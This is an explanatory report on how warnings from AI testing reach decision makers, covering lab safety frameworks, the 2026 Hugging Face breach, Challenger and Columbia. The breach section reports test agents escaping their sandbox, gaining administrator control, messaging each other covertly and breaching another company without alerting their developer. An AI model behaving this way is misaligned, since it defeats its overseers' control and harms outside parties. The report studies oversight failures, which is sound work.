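The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant training and deployment decisions and made sure the policy had enough resources. According to Stelling and colleagues, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the officer and the chief executive. The two shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. Before a deployment went ahead, the Trust also received the safeguards report and any internal or external feedback.

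The advantage of a named officer over a committee is that an employee with a worrying result knows whom to tell, and everyone knows who should have acted if nothing happens. Under the 2025 policy, staff could also tell the officer anonymously if they thought the company was breaking its own rules. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's main job was to make decisions or to challenge them. An officer who approves a release and then receives a complaint about it has to judge their own work. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board.

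Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company introduced in February 2026, relies on documents called Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, these reports include the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Anthropic can also use them to state that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed itself.

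The reports usually only explain a decision. The exception is when Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on "marginal risk", the extra danger that a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report, which gives them a say in the decision. Suppose rival chatbots already answer the red-teamer's questions in Yoruba. Anthropic could argue, perhaps correctly, that fixing its own filter would make little difference. Any company under pressure to launch will find this argument attractive, and it becomes easier to make as other companies' standards fall, so it makes sense to have people further from the launch check it.

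Anthropic also promised an independent review when a report concerns a "highly capable" model and the company considers the report significantly redacted. GovAI describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. Both conditions depend partly on how Anthropic judges its own model and redactions, which weakens the check.

In April, Anthropic gave the Trust more power to start a review itself. Version 3.2 of the policy lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. These briefings avoid part of the difficulty with OpenAI's board committee, because the company updates the Trust even when the Trust has no particular question. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate sections on choosing outside reviewers and on what they can access and when.

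The Trust's new powers apply near the top of the company, where they make it harder for leaders to use a weak argument without anyone noticing. They help less when a result is missing from the Risk Report, though a good outside reviewer might ask which languages the company had tested.

### What other developers publish

Stelling and colleagues also examined frameworks from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They describe the versions in force at the time of scoring, mostly in 2025, and the companies may have changed their procedures since.

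Amazon was unusually precise about who must be told of a bad result. If an evaluation exceeds one of its critical thresholds, the team that ran it has to tell the senior vice president responsible for developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The vice president probably wants the model to launch, but can't keep the result from the other two. The rule's weakness is that it applies only to evaluations with a threshold. It would not cover six bad answers that a red-teamer got in Yoruba unless somebody had already turned the prompts into such an evaluation.

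Google DeepMind was vaguer about the role of its governance bodies. By 2025 the company had a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, so staff may well have had somewhere to send a worrying result. However, its framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies gave advice or exercised oversight. In the framework, the company explained more clearly how it decides whether a model can go ahead.

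Microsoft gave designated senior executives the authority to manage risk. It also had a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework did not clearly define that person's duties. Microsoft's internal auditors could examine how the company applied the framework, but it was unclear whether they would check that the safeguards worked or only that staff had followed the procedure. An audit that checked only procedure could miss the problem in the Yoruba case, even if staff had completed every form correctly.

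Meta's framework mentioned a leadership team and consultation with outside experts "where relevant". Meta also committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A tester would therefore have to show that the model helps with a dangerous task and that existing tools don't already make the task possible, and the second is much harder to show in a week.

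xAI's framework was vague about how the company decides on a release, and it provided for no formal reporting to senior management or the board. It did describe steps for responding to an incident in some detail, but xAI kept discretion over each of them.

The best-known Chinese developers had published even less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and MiniMax had not published frameworks, and of the four, only Zhipu AI and MiniMax had made the Seoul commitments. These companies may still have internal procedures. The interviews by Ren and colleagues show that red-teaming takes place in China, but not how a particular frontier developer gets the results to the person who approves a launch.

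### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organization SaferAI, compared these documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each of the twelve companies on every criterion, from 0% for not mentioning it to 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may"). One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

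Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The table below gives the governance scores, which are the most relevant to how findings reach a release decision. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy.

| Developer | Who receives findings or makes decisions | Oversight above management | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer received two reports and decided; since February 2026, Risk Reports explain the company's decisions | The board and the Trust must approve Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk; the Trust gets regular briefings | 49% |
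| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group reviews two reports and makes a recommendation; the chief executive or a delegate decides | A board committee can review decisions and require reports; the board can reverse decisions | 35% |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives have authority over risk | Internal audit of uncertain scope; little on the board | 25% |
| Amazon | A senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel receive results above a critical threshold | Little on the board | 21% |
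| xAI | Vague | Little on the board | 16% |
| Meta | A leadership team, with outside experts where relevant | Little on the board | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Governance bodies with an unclear role | Little on the board | 12% |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No published framework | No published framework | Not scored |

One of the governance criteria asks whether a company has people whose job is to advise management and challenge its decisions. The highest score was 50%, which went to OpenAI, NVIDIA and G42. OpenAI earned it for its Safety Advisory Group, though the researchers noted that leadership can decide without the group. NVIDIA earned it for interviewing its engineers to get a fuller picture of a model's capabilities and possible threats. G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board for frontier AI. Anthropic and Meta received 25%. Anthropic asked for feedback from inside and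 outside the company but had no permanent body to challenge its leaders. The other seven companies scored 10% or less.

The two leading companies had almost opposite structures. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee and Anthropic 10%, while Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, a criterion on which most companies scored zero. A committee can have a biologist and an engineer examine the same result, while an executive is easier to find and hold responsible. The researchers did not measure which arrangement gets more findings to a decision maker.

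The median for governance was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75%. This gap was wider than in the other three groups. The gap suggests that companies could improve their governance a good deal without inventing new practices. The 75% figure is a little optimistic, because it combines practices that no single company has tried to run together. For example, Naver, a South Korean company, leaves the final decision to its board or a risk committee, while Anthropic's 2025 policy had an officer approve deployments. A company that adopted both practices would have to decide whose approval is final.

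Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. The companies did much worse on bringing testers' findings into that decision. None scored above 10% for using red-teaming results to update its account of how a model could cause harm, and all twelve scored zero on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. A company can therefore have a clear rule about who approves a launch without requiring anyone to tell that person what testers found.

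The scores are based on companies' documents rather than their practice, so a company can score well with impressive paperwork that it ignores. The researchers also checked only whether a company described a process, without judging the quality of that process. Their ranking depends on what they chose to assess. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

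xAI provides an example of the difference between a document and what a company does. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. OpenAI's 90% for its advisory committee has the same limitation, since the researchers could read what the committee was supposed to receive but had no way to check what reached it.

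## Where did the warnings stop before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is possible to trace roughly how far several earlier warnings got. OpenAI staff had come across signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, and two employees had complained to executives months earlier about how the company monitored its tests. The decision here was whether to keep a test running rather than whether to release a model, but a warning had to pass through the same six steps to affect it.

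Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and the company's summary of it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had reasons to choose its words carefully in describing its own failure, so some of the phrasing deserves a close reading.

### From the first sighting to the breach

In May, some of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. Some also reached the internet during tasks where OpenAI had tried to block access. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account of that week does not name the team or explain what it did next.

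On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using a message board and finding routes through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. It is unclear from the word "advised" who had the authority to stop the test, or whether that person heard about the alert.

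Their advice may have seemed sensible at the time, because the evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Scanning that would cause alarm on an accounting department's network could look normal in a test of hacking ability.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders opened a security incident. This time they found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had both internet access and a message board again.

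OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. Yet responders had traced the June alert to a message board only eight days before. The leaders may never have been told, or they may have received a report that mentioned the board without explaining why it mattered, and OpenAI's wording fits either explanation.

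The missing information could have changed the fix. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. It later found that unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The security team closed the routes it had found but did not change the model's tendency to look for others. Anyone who understood this on 5 July would have had good reason to ask whether it was safe to restart the same evaluations two days later.

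The agents' breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer concerned about whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about different activity inside OpenAI prompted another investigation. A day later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies compared what they knew. Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's shared service in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

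After that, teams from across OpenAI reported regularly to executives, and by 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the main model. This suggests that staff could get top management's attention once they recognized an emergency. It is weaker evidence about June, because a breach that another company has already made public is much easier to recognize as urgent than a message board.

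### The e-mails that reached executives

The New York Times reported another warning in September. According to the story, reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed top executives months before the breach. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

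The reporters saw the messages, so there is little reason to doubt the exchange took place. The claim about what happened afterwards rests on the two employees, who spoke anonymously. The word "ignored" in the headline is slightly misleading. The executives answered the employees and gave a reason, so "overruled" would be more accurate.

The e-mails appear to have given a different kind of warning from the later alerts. The employees pointed to a weakness in monitoring, while the team in late May saw agents doing something OpenAI had tried to prevent. If the e-mails came first, the employees could not have cited the message board. An executive can easily put a launch date ahead of a general worry about monitoring, but might have found that harder with a record of agents reaching the internet without permission. There is no public evidence that anyone connected the e-mails with what the team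 saw.

It also matters which executives received the e-mails. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the same story, adds that employees said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the chief executive or a delegate has the final say on a release. If the employees were right, a warning that a release schedule was making testing unsafe concerned both security and release decisions, which mostly belonged to different people.

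Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising them. He added that the company needed to improve its safety work faster. Those channels do not address the complaint, because the two employees had no trouble reaching executives. Similar complaints predated their e-mails. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

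### Placing the warnings on the six steps

The table below shows how far each warning seems to have got. "Stopped" means the warning had no further effect on whether testing continued.

| Warning | Who is known to have had it | What they did | Step at which it probably stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails, months before the breach | Two employees and top executives | Executives kept to the testing schedule | Decision |
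| Sighting in late May | An internal team | Unpublished | Interpretation or reporting |
| Alert on 27 June | Responders and on-call staff | Advised that the evaluation could continue | Interpretation, with little sign of a report to leaders |
| Outage and alert on 4 and 5 July | Responders and the leaders of the incident response | Repaired the service and resumed evaluations | Interpretation |

It is easiest to see where the e-mails stopped. The monitoring signals appear to have stopped at a lower level, but it is hard to tell whether people misjudged them, kept them to themselves or passed them to somebody who did nothing.

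The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a firmer view in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He concludes that on multiple occasions an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and chose not to intervene, halt the work or tell anyone higher up. This is plausible, but OpenAI's documents establish only that the significance of the behaviour was not apparent to the leaders of the July response. In May, the team may have told a research manager who had no part in that response. Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning, and without that reasoning it is difficult to know what anyone chose to do.

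In late May, one team at OpenAI knew that the company's models were reaching the internet, but the people who later decided to restart the evaluations seem not to have known. News reports sometimes obscure this gap by attributing the team's knowledge to the whole company. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company knew.

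The independent investigation does not establish where the warnings stopped. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report covers 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt describes 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI defined as in scope for the incident. The sighting in late May falls outside both periods. They also set out to understand how the models behaved, rather than why staff let the test continue.

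Even within those limits, the three investigators had far too much to read. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. The investigators relied on one of OpenAI's own models for much of the analysis and received a much more complete dataset only near the end. Jackson and Ford object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they could see.

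OpenAI admits that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could ...". The appeal to hindsight has some force as a defence, because on-call staff may deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Letting the test run would look much more reasonable if they had seen two hundred alerts like the one on 27 June than if they had seen two. OpenAI has not published a figure that would let outsiders judge. Its admission is also weaker than Constantin's headline, since an earlier response might still have failed to prevent the breach.

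More evidence may come from legal investigations. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. Messages from late May and 27 June would be particularly useful because they could show what staff thought was happening before they knew the outcome.

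### What Galbraith's four strategies might have changed

Lateral relations would probably have helped most with the alerts in June and July. A security responder would have seen the message board as part of a network intrusion, while an alignment researcher might have seen it as a sign that separate agents were learning to cooperate against their instructions. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident and can require several specialist teams. Daft and Lengel thought people should resolve this kind of ambiguity by talking. A call on 27 June from the on-call staff to an alignment researcher might have been enough, but the staff would have had a reason to call only if they doubted that the test was behaving normally.

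Better vertical information systems could have connected events that different people saw at different times. If the team in May had recorded "agents exchanging messages, unexpected internet access" in a company-wide log, then in June, responders searching for a similar case would have learned that the behaviour was a month old and had appeared in other work. On 5 July, the response leaders could have found both entries before they approved the restart. The log would not have forced them to wait, but they would have had to restart the evaluations knowing that this was the third sign of trouble.

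More monitoring is a less certain remedy. OpenAI says that its current system, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is hard to assess because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation to better detect the behaviour involved in this incident. If the current system uses those improvements, it has an advantage that no system could have had in July. A person would also still have had to interpret the alert. The tool that raised the alert on 27 June worked, but the test continued for another week. OpenAI's plans for a new incident procedure, which would specify who can stop a test, may therefore matter as much as its plans for detection.

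OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers who were running the evaluation, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. If those researchers had worked in a self-contained unit with security and alignment specialists, the alert might have reached them more directly, and they could have investigated it themselves. But the May episodes that OpenAI describes took place in training runs and other research, while the June alert concerned a cybersecurity evaluation. Teams that solve more of their own problems have fewer occasions to tell each other about them, so self-contained units could have made it even less likely that anyone would connect the May episodes to the June alert.

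Spare time would have been most useful between 5 and 7 July. Responders had taken the attacked service offline and preserved its storage, so anyone with time could probably still have read the agents' messages. Evaluations were running again within two days. Spare time would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask why the agents had attacked the service, as well as how. OpenAI paused some of its work after the breach, when the reason for doing so was obvious.

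Slack in the schedule is also the only one of the four strategies that addresses the reason the executives gave in their reply to the e-mails, which was the release schedule. With a month to spare, they could have improved monitoring with less disruption to the release. The other strategies would have helped less, because the executives already had the employees' warning. A log or a joint group might have given the employees stronger evidence for a second attempt, but neither could have obliged anyone to accept it.

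### Would ordinary security practice have been enough?

Some critics think OpenAI needed only competent security, not a new theory of organization. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that companies could analyse their agents' logs. He called this "101 of agent monitoring" and said he did not know why frontier labs weren't doing it. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its infrastructure.

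Other evidence in the Times story supports them. Independent researchers had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that could expose its code and users' chats. They said the company initially disregarded their reports. Pusateri said OpenAI acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. If the researchers are right, the trouble getting warnings acted on went well beyond tests of new models, and a special channel for findings about AI behaviour would have fixed only part of it.

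OpenAI, by contrast, describes the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings. The events of 7 and 8 July support this view, because responders took several ordinary security measures and the agents found a way around them almost immediately. The view also suits OpenAI, since a new scientific problem is less embarrassing than neglected routine security work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, also blames both causes. He told the Times that OpenAI had poor controls and had trained its models carelessly enough to make them prone to such behaviour, and that other AI companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge.

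The critics' argument is strongest for 27 June. The on-call staff did not need to know why the agents were sending messages before pausing the evaluation. They knew a test had spread beyond its intended limits, and in most security work that is reason enough to contain it first and investigate afterwards. By 5 July, after administrator-level control had been lost, there was even more reason to keep the tests off. Ordinary security practice is less helpful for deciding when to restart them, because that depends on what the model is likely to try next, and the people best placed to judge that were probably not on the security team.

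## Does bad news survive the chain of command?

A tester who finds a problem usually tells a manager, who may pass it up through other managers to someone who can delay the release. Galbraith's model explains how this chain gets overloaded when too many exceptions reach the top at once. But bad news can get lost even when the people at the top have time for it, often because the people who should pass it on are reluctant to.

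### What a hierarchy does well

A chain of command makes it clear who decides. If the language team and the biology team disagree about the gap in the Yoruba safeguard, they can take the dispute to the first manager above them both, and they have to accept her answer. Without her, the dispute might not be settled by launch day. She can also compare projects, which a team that sees only its own findings can't do. She may know that another model has the same gap, or that the only engineer who could fix it is busy with a more dangerous problem.

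NASA's space shuttle programme had an elaborate chain of this kind. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) describes four levels of review before each launch. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. NASA's project managers reviewed those certificates, followed by the shuttle programme manager and finally an associate administrator at headquarters. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's last flight, managers called off a launch because of strong crosswinds. They then asked everyone involved whether anything would prevent a launch the next morning.

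The chain of command relayed information about the wind well, but wind is easy to measure, and reporting it doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake or contradict a superior.

### Why people soften bad news

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called people's reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes their 1970 experiment, in which participants believed they were comparing deodorants. They overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately for either very good or very bad news. When he walked in, nine participants in the good-news group gave him the full message at once, but only two in the bad-news group did. The bad-news group was more likely to tell him to call home without mentioning what kind of news awaited him. Both groups felt equally responsible for passing on the message, so the difference probably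 wasn't due to people thinking it was somebody else's job.

Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, describes the typical effect in such experiments as medium-sized, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. In one of his own experiments, students gave a friend or a stranger the result of a bogus test of social perception. They waited longer to reveal a low score, and questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. A manager does much the same thing when they blame the translation for six bad answers but would not have questioned it after twenty good ones.

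Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. In a 1987 experiment, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson found that people delayed bad news only when they thought the recipient could see them, which suggests that they were protecting their image. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine telling a close friend about an exam result. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted their reluctance much better than fear of blame. The motive matters when a company chooses a remedy, because an anonymous channel may help a tester who fears blame but will do less for one who doesn't want to spoil a colleague's launch.

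People who deliver bad news have some reason to fear blame. In an experiment reported in The Psychologist, one assistant picked a number in a draw for $2 and another read it out. People who didn't win rated the assistant who read it out as less likeable than winners did.

Most of these experiments involved students and news about somebody's personal luck or ability, so they are only indirect evidence about companies. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance and other industries, recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Thirty percent mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% fear of damaging a relationship, 25% a belief that speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% fear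 of punishment. About a third mentioned their own inexperience or low rank. Most of those who had kept quiet believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

The 85% figure includes anyone who had ever kept quiet about a concern, so it does not mean that bosses missed 85% of concerns. The employees had also volunteered for a study about speaking up, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. Many of the concerns were about pay or an incompetent colleague. Most of the employees who could raise only some issues felt able to discuss particular tasks and projects but not the organization in general. The red-teamer may therefore find it easier to send her manager six transcripts than to tell him that he tests too few languages.

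Managers can make silence less likely. In 1986, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a large public utility. According to The Decision Lab, employees distorted information less when they trusted their supervisor and found them supportive, and more when they were unsure of their role. A contractor at an AI lab who doesn't know whether reporting a flaw in the safeguards is part of her job may be similarly prone to distorting what she reports.

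### When the messenger wants a different decision

A manager who isn't afraid of anybody may still soften a report because he wants a different outcome than the decision maker does. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. They proved that when the two want different things, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the report can be more informative when their preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in part of the proof, but the theorem still holds.

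Suppose the danger of a flaw is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and a manager reports it to an executive. The executive wants a response exactly as strong as the danger. The manager is thinking about the launch date and always wants a response 0.1 weaker. If the executive believed his figures, the manager would understate the danger by 0.1. If she corrected for this, he would understate it further, so exact figures would soon become useless.

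The manager can still convey some information with two words, calling the flaw "minor" if the danger is below 0.7 and "serious" if it is above. The executive responds with the middle of the range, 0.35 for "minor" and 0.85 for "serious". When the danger is exactly 0.7, the manager would like a response of 0.6, halfway between the two, so he has no reason to prefer either word.

If the manager wants a response weaker by *b* than the executive does, the boundary between flaws the manager calls minor and more severe ones is at 0.5 + 2*b*. When *b* is 0.05, the manager can use three words for severity instead of two. When *b* is 0.25, the boundary reaches 1, so the manager calls every flaw minor and the executive learns nothing.

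If the tester always wants a slightly weaker response than the executive does, "minor" becomes the vaguer label, and that is where vagueness does the most harm. With a difference of only 0.1, "minor" covers 70% of the possible dangers, including some quite bad ones. If the tester always wants a stronger response, "serious" covers most flaws, and the executive can't tell which are urgent.

The model assumes that the executive knows the direction and size of the manager's bias. An executive who takes "minor" at face value will do worse. The model also assumes that she can't check what he tells her. If the manager has to attach the six transcripts, he will find it much harder to choose a convenient word.

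### Five handovers and a second route

Suppose a red-teamer's report includes the caveat "we tested the filter properly only in English". The report passes through five handovers on its way to an executive, and the caveat has an 85% chance of being kept at each one. If the handovers are independent, the caveat reaches the executive 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

The company could add a second route, such as a safety officer who reads the original reports. If the first route fails 56% of the time and the second fails half the time, independently of the first, both fail 28% of the time (0.56 × 0.5). The executive therefore hears of the caveat 72% of the time.

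But both routes may fail for the same reason. The safety officer may be just as busy in launch week as the managers, or may share their belief that the filter understands every language. The table below varies how often both routes fail together, while keeping the first route's success rate at 44% and the second's at 50%.

| Arrangement | Chance that the caveat arrives |
|---|---|
| Five handovers, no second route | 44% |
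| Second route, independent of the first | 72% |
| Second route, with a shared cause that blocks both 40% of the time | 57% |
| Second route that fails only when the first also fails | 50% |
| Two handovers, no second route | 72% |

If the two routes overlap completely, the second adds 6 percentage points instead of 28 to the chance that a warning gets through. Cutting the chain from five handovers to two helps as much as adding an independent route, although the remaining managers will each have more to read. These probabilities are invented, and the risk of losing a warning may not be the same at every handover. In the best-documented case, the warning got through most of the chain before stopping at one person.

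### Challenger: the call that left out the seals

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster to keep hot gas from escaping. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

After an O-ring failed on a 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a formal constraint on later launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the senior officials who reviewed the flight before launch knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers. Several inches of paperwork from the launch reviews did not mention the O-ring problem.

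On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They arranged a teleconference with NASA for that evening. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold, hard rubber would take longer to seal the joint. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, although he and a colleague had been trying to get the data since October.

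Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy challenged the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching.

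Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly. That night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

NASA's Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, had heard the whole argument. His deputy had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the program manager one level above, who could have delayed the launch. Reinartz testified that he decided not to. He and Mulloy did phone Aldrich at about 11:30 that night, to tell him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they didn't mention the danger the seals posed to the crew. Sea conditions were in NASA's written launch criteria, while the temperature of the seals was not, and Mulloy considered the seals a matter that his own level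 had resolved.

It was 36°F (2°C) when Challenger lifted off the next morning. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Aldrich and three other key officials, including the launch director and the associate administrator at the top of the chain, told the commission they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

The commission thought the officials who approved the launch would probably have postponed it if they had known all the facts, and the launch director agreed. This is plausible, but officials have an incentive to say so after a disaster. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, also testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers opposed the flight. But he had heard before the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against flying below 53°F. Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch reassured him,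 and he told nobody above him. A warning may have little effect if it arrives with the news that somebody has already dealt with it.

### How the damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because she thought it was a case of misconduct. The commission's report seemed to describe managers who knowingly broke the rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts what she concluded after reading the original records. She decided that the commission had misunderstood NASA's technical language and that the managers had consistently followed the agency's own procedures.

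In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan called this pattern "the normalization of deviance". Engineers could inspect the booster's O-ring seals only after a flight. When they found damage, they worked out a fix, and the next shuttle came back safely. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until people treated as routine what would once have alarmed them. Testimony from Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, shows how this affected reporting. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have brought it to his office.

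*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, adds another of Vaughan's terms, "structural secrecy", which describes how layers of administration keep people from knowing what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything.

Vaughan's account suggests that telling Aldrich earlier might not have been enough. If he had received the paperwork in 1985, he would probably have read that the erosion was an acceptable risk, because the people who understood it best believed that. The Presidential Commission's history of the joint partly supports her. The commission wrote that managers first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as acceptable. But her theory explains the years before the launch better than the last night. By then, several engineers no longer considered the risk normal and told NASA so, but Reinartz still didn't pass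 their objection on.

### Columbia: the pictures nobody took

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers spotted the impact on film the next day. According to NASA (2011), foam had often come off on earlier flights, but nobody had seen such a large piece strike so late in the ascent.

The launch film could not show how badly the foam had damaged Columbia's wing. Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, to look into getting pictures from the military. The military's secret equipment could photograph the shuttle in orbit far better than anything NASA owned. NASA had formal procedures for requesting this help but had rarely used them.

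The New York Times (2003) reported that NASA officially withdrew one informal request for pictures of the space shuttle Columbia, and that a senior official at headquarters turned down an outside offer of help. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said she never learned of the requests. Furniss reported that Hal Gehman, chairman of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told Congress that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting the offer. Columbia broke apart on its way home, killing all seven crew members. Gehman said it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome.

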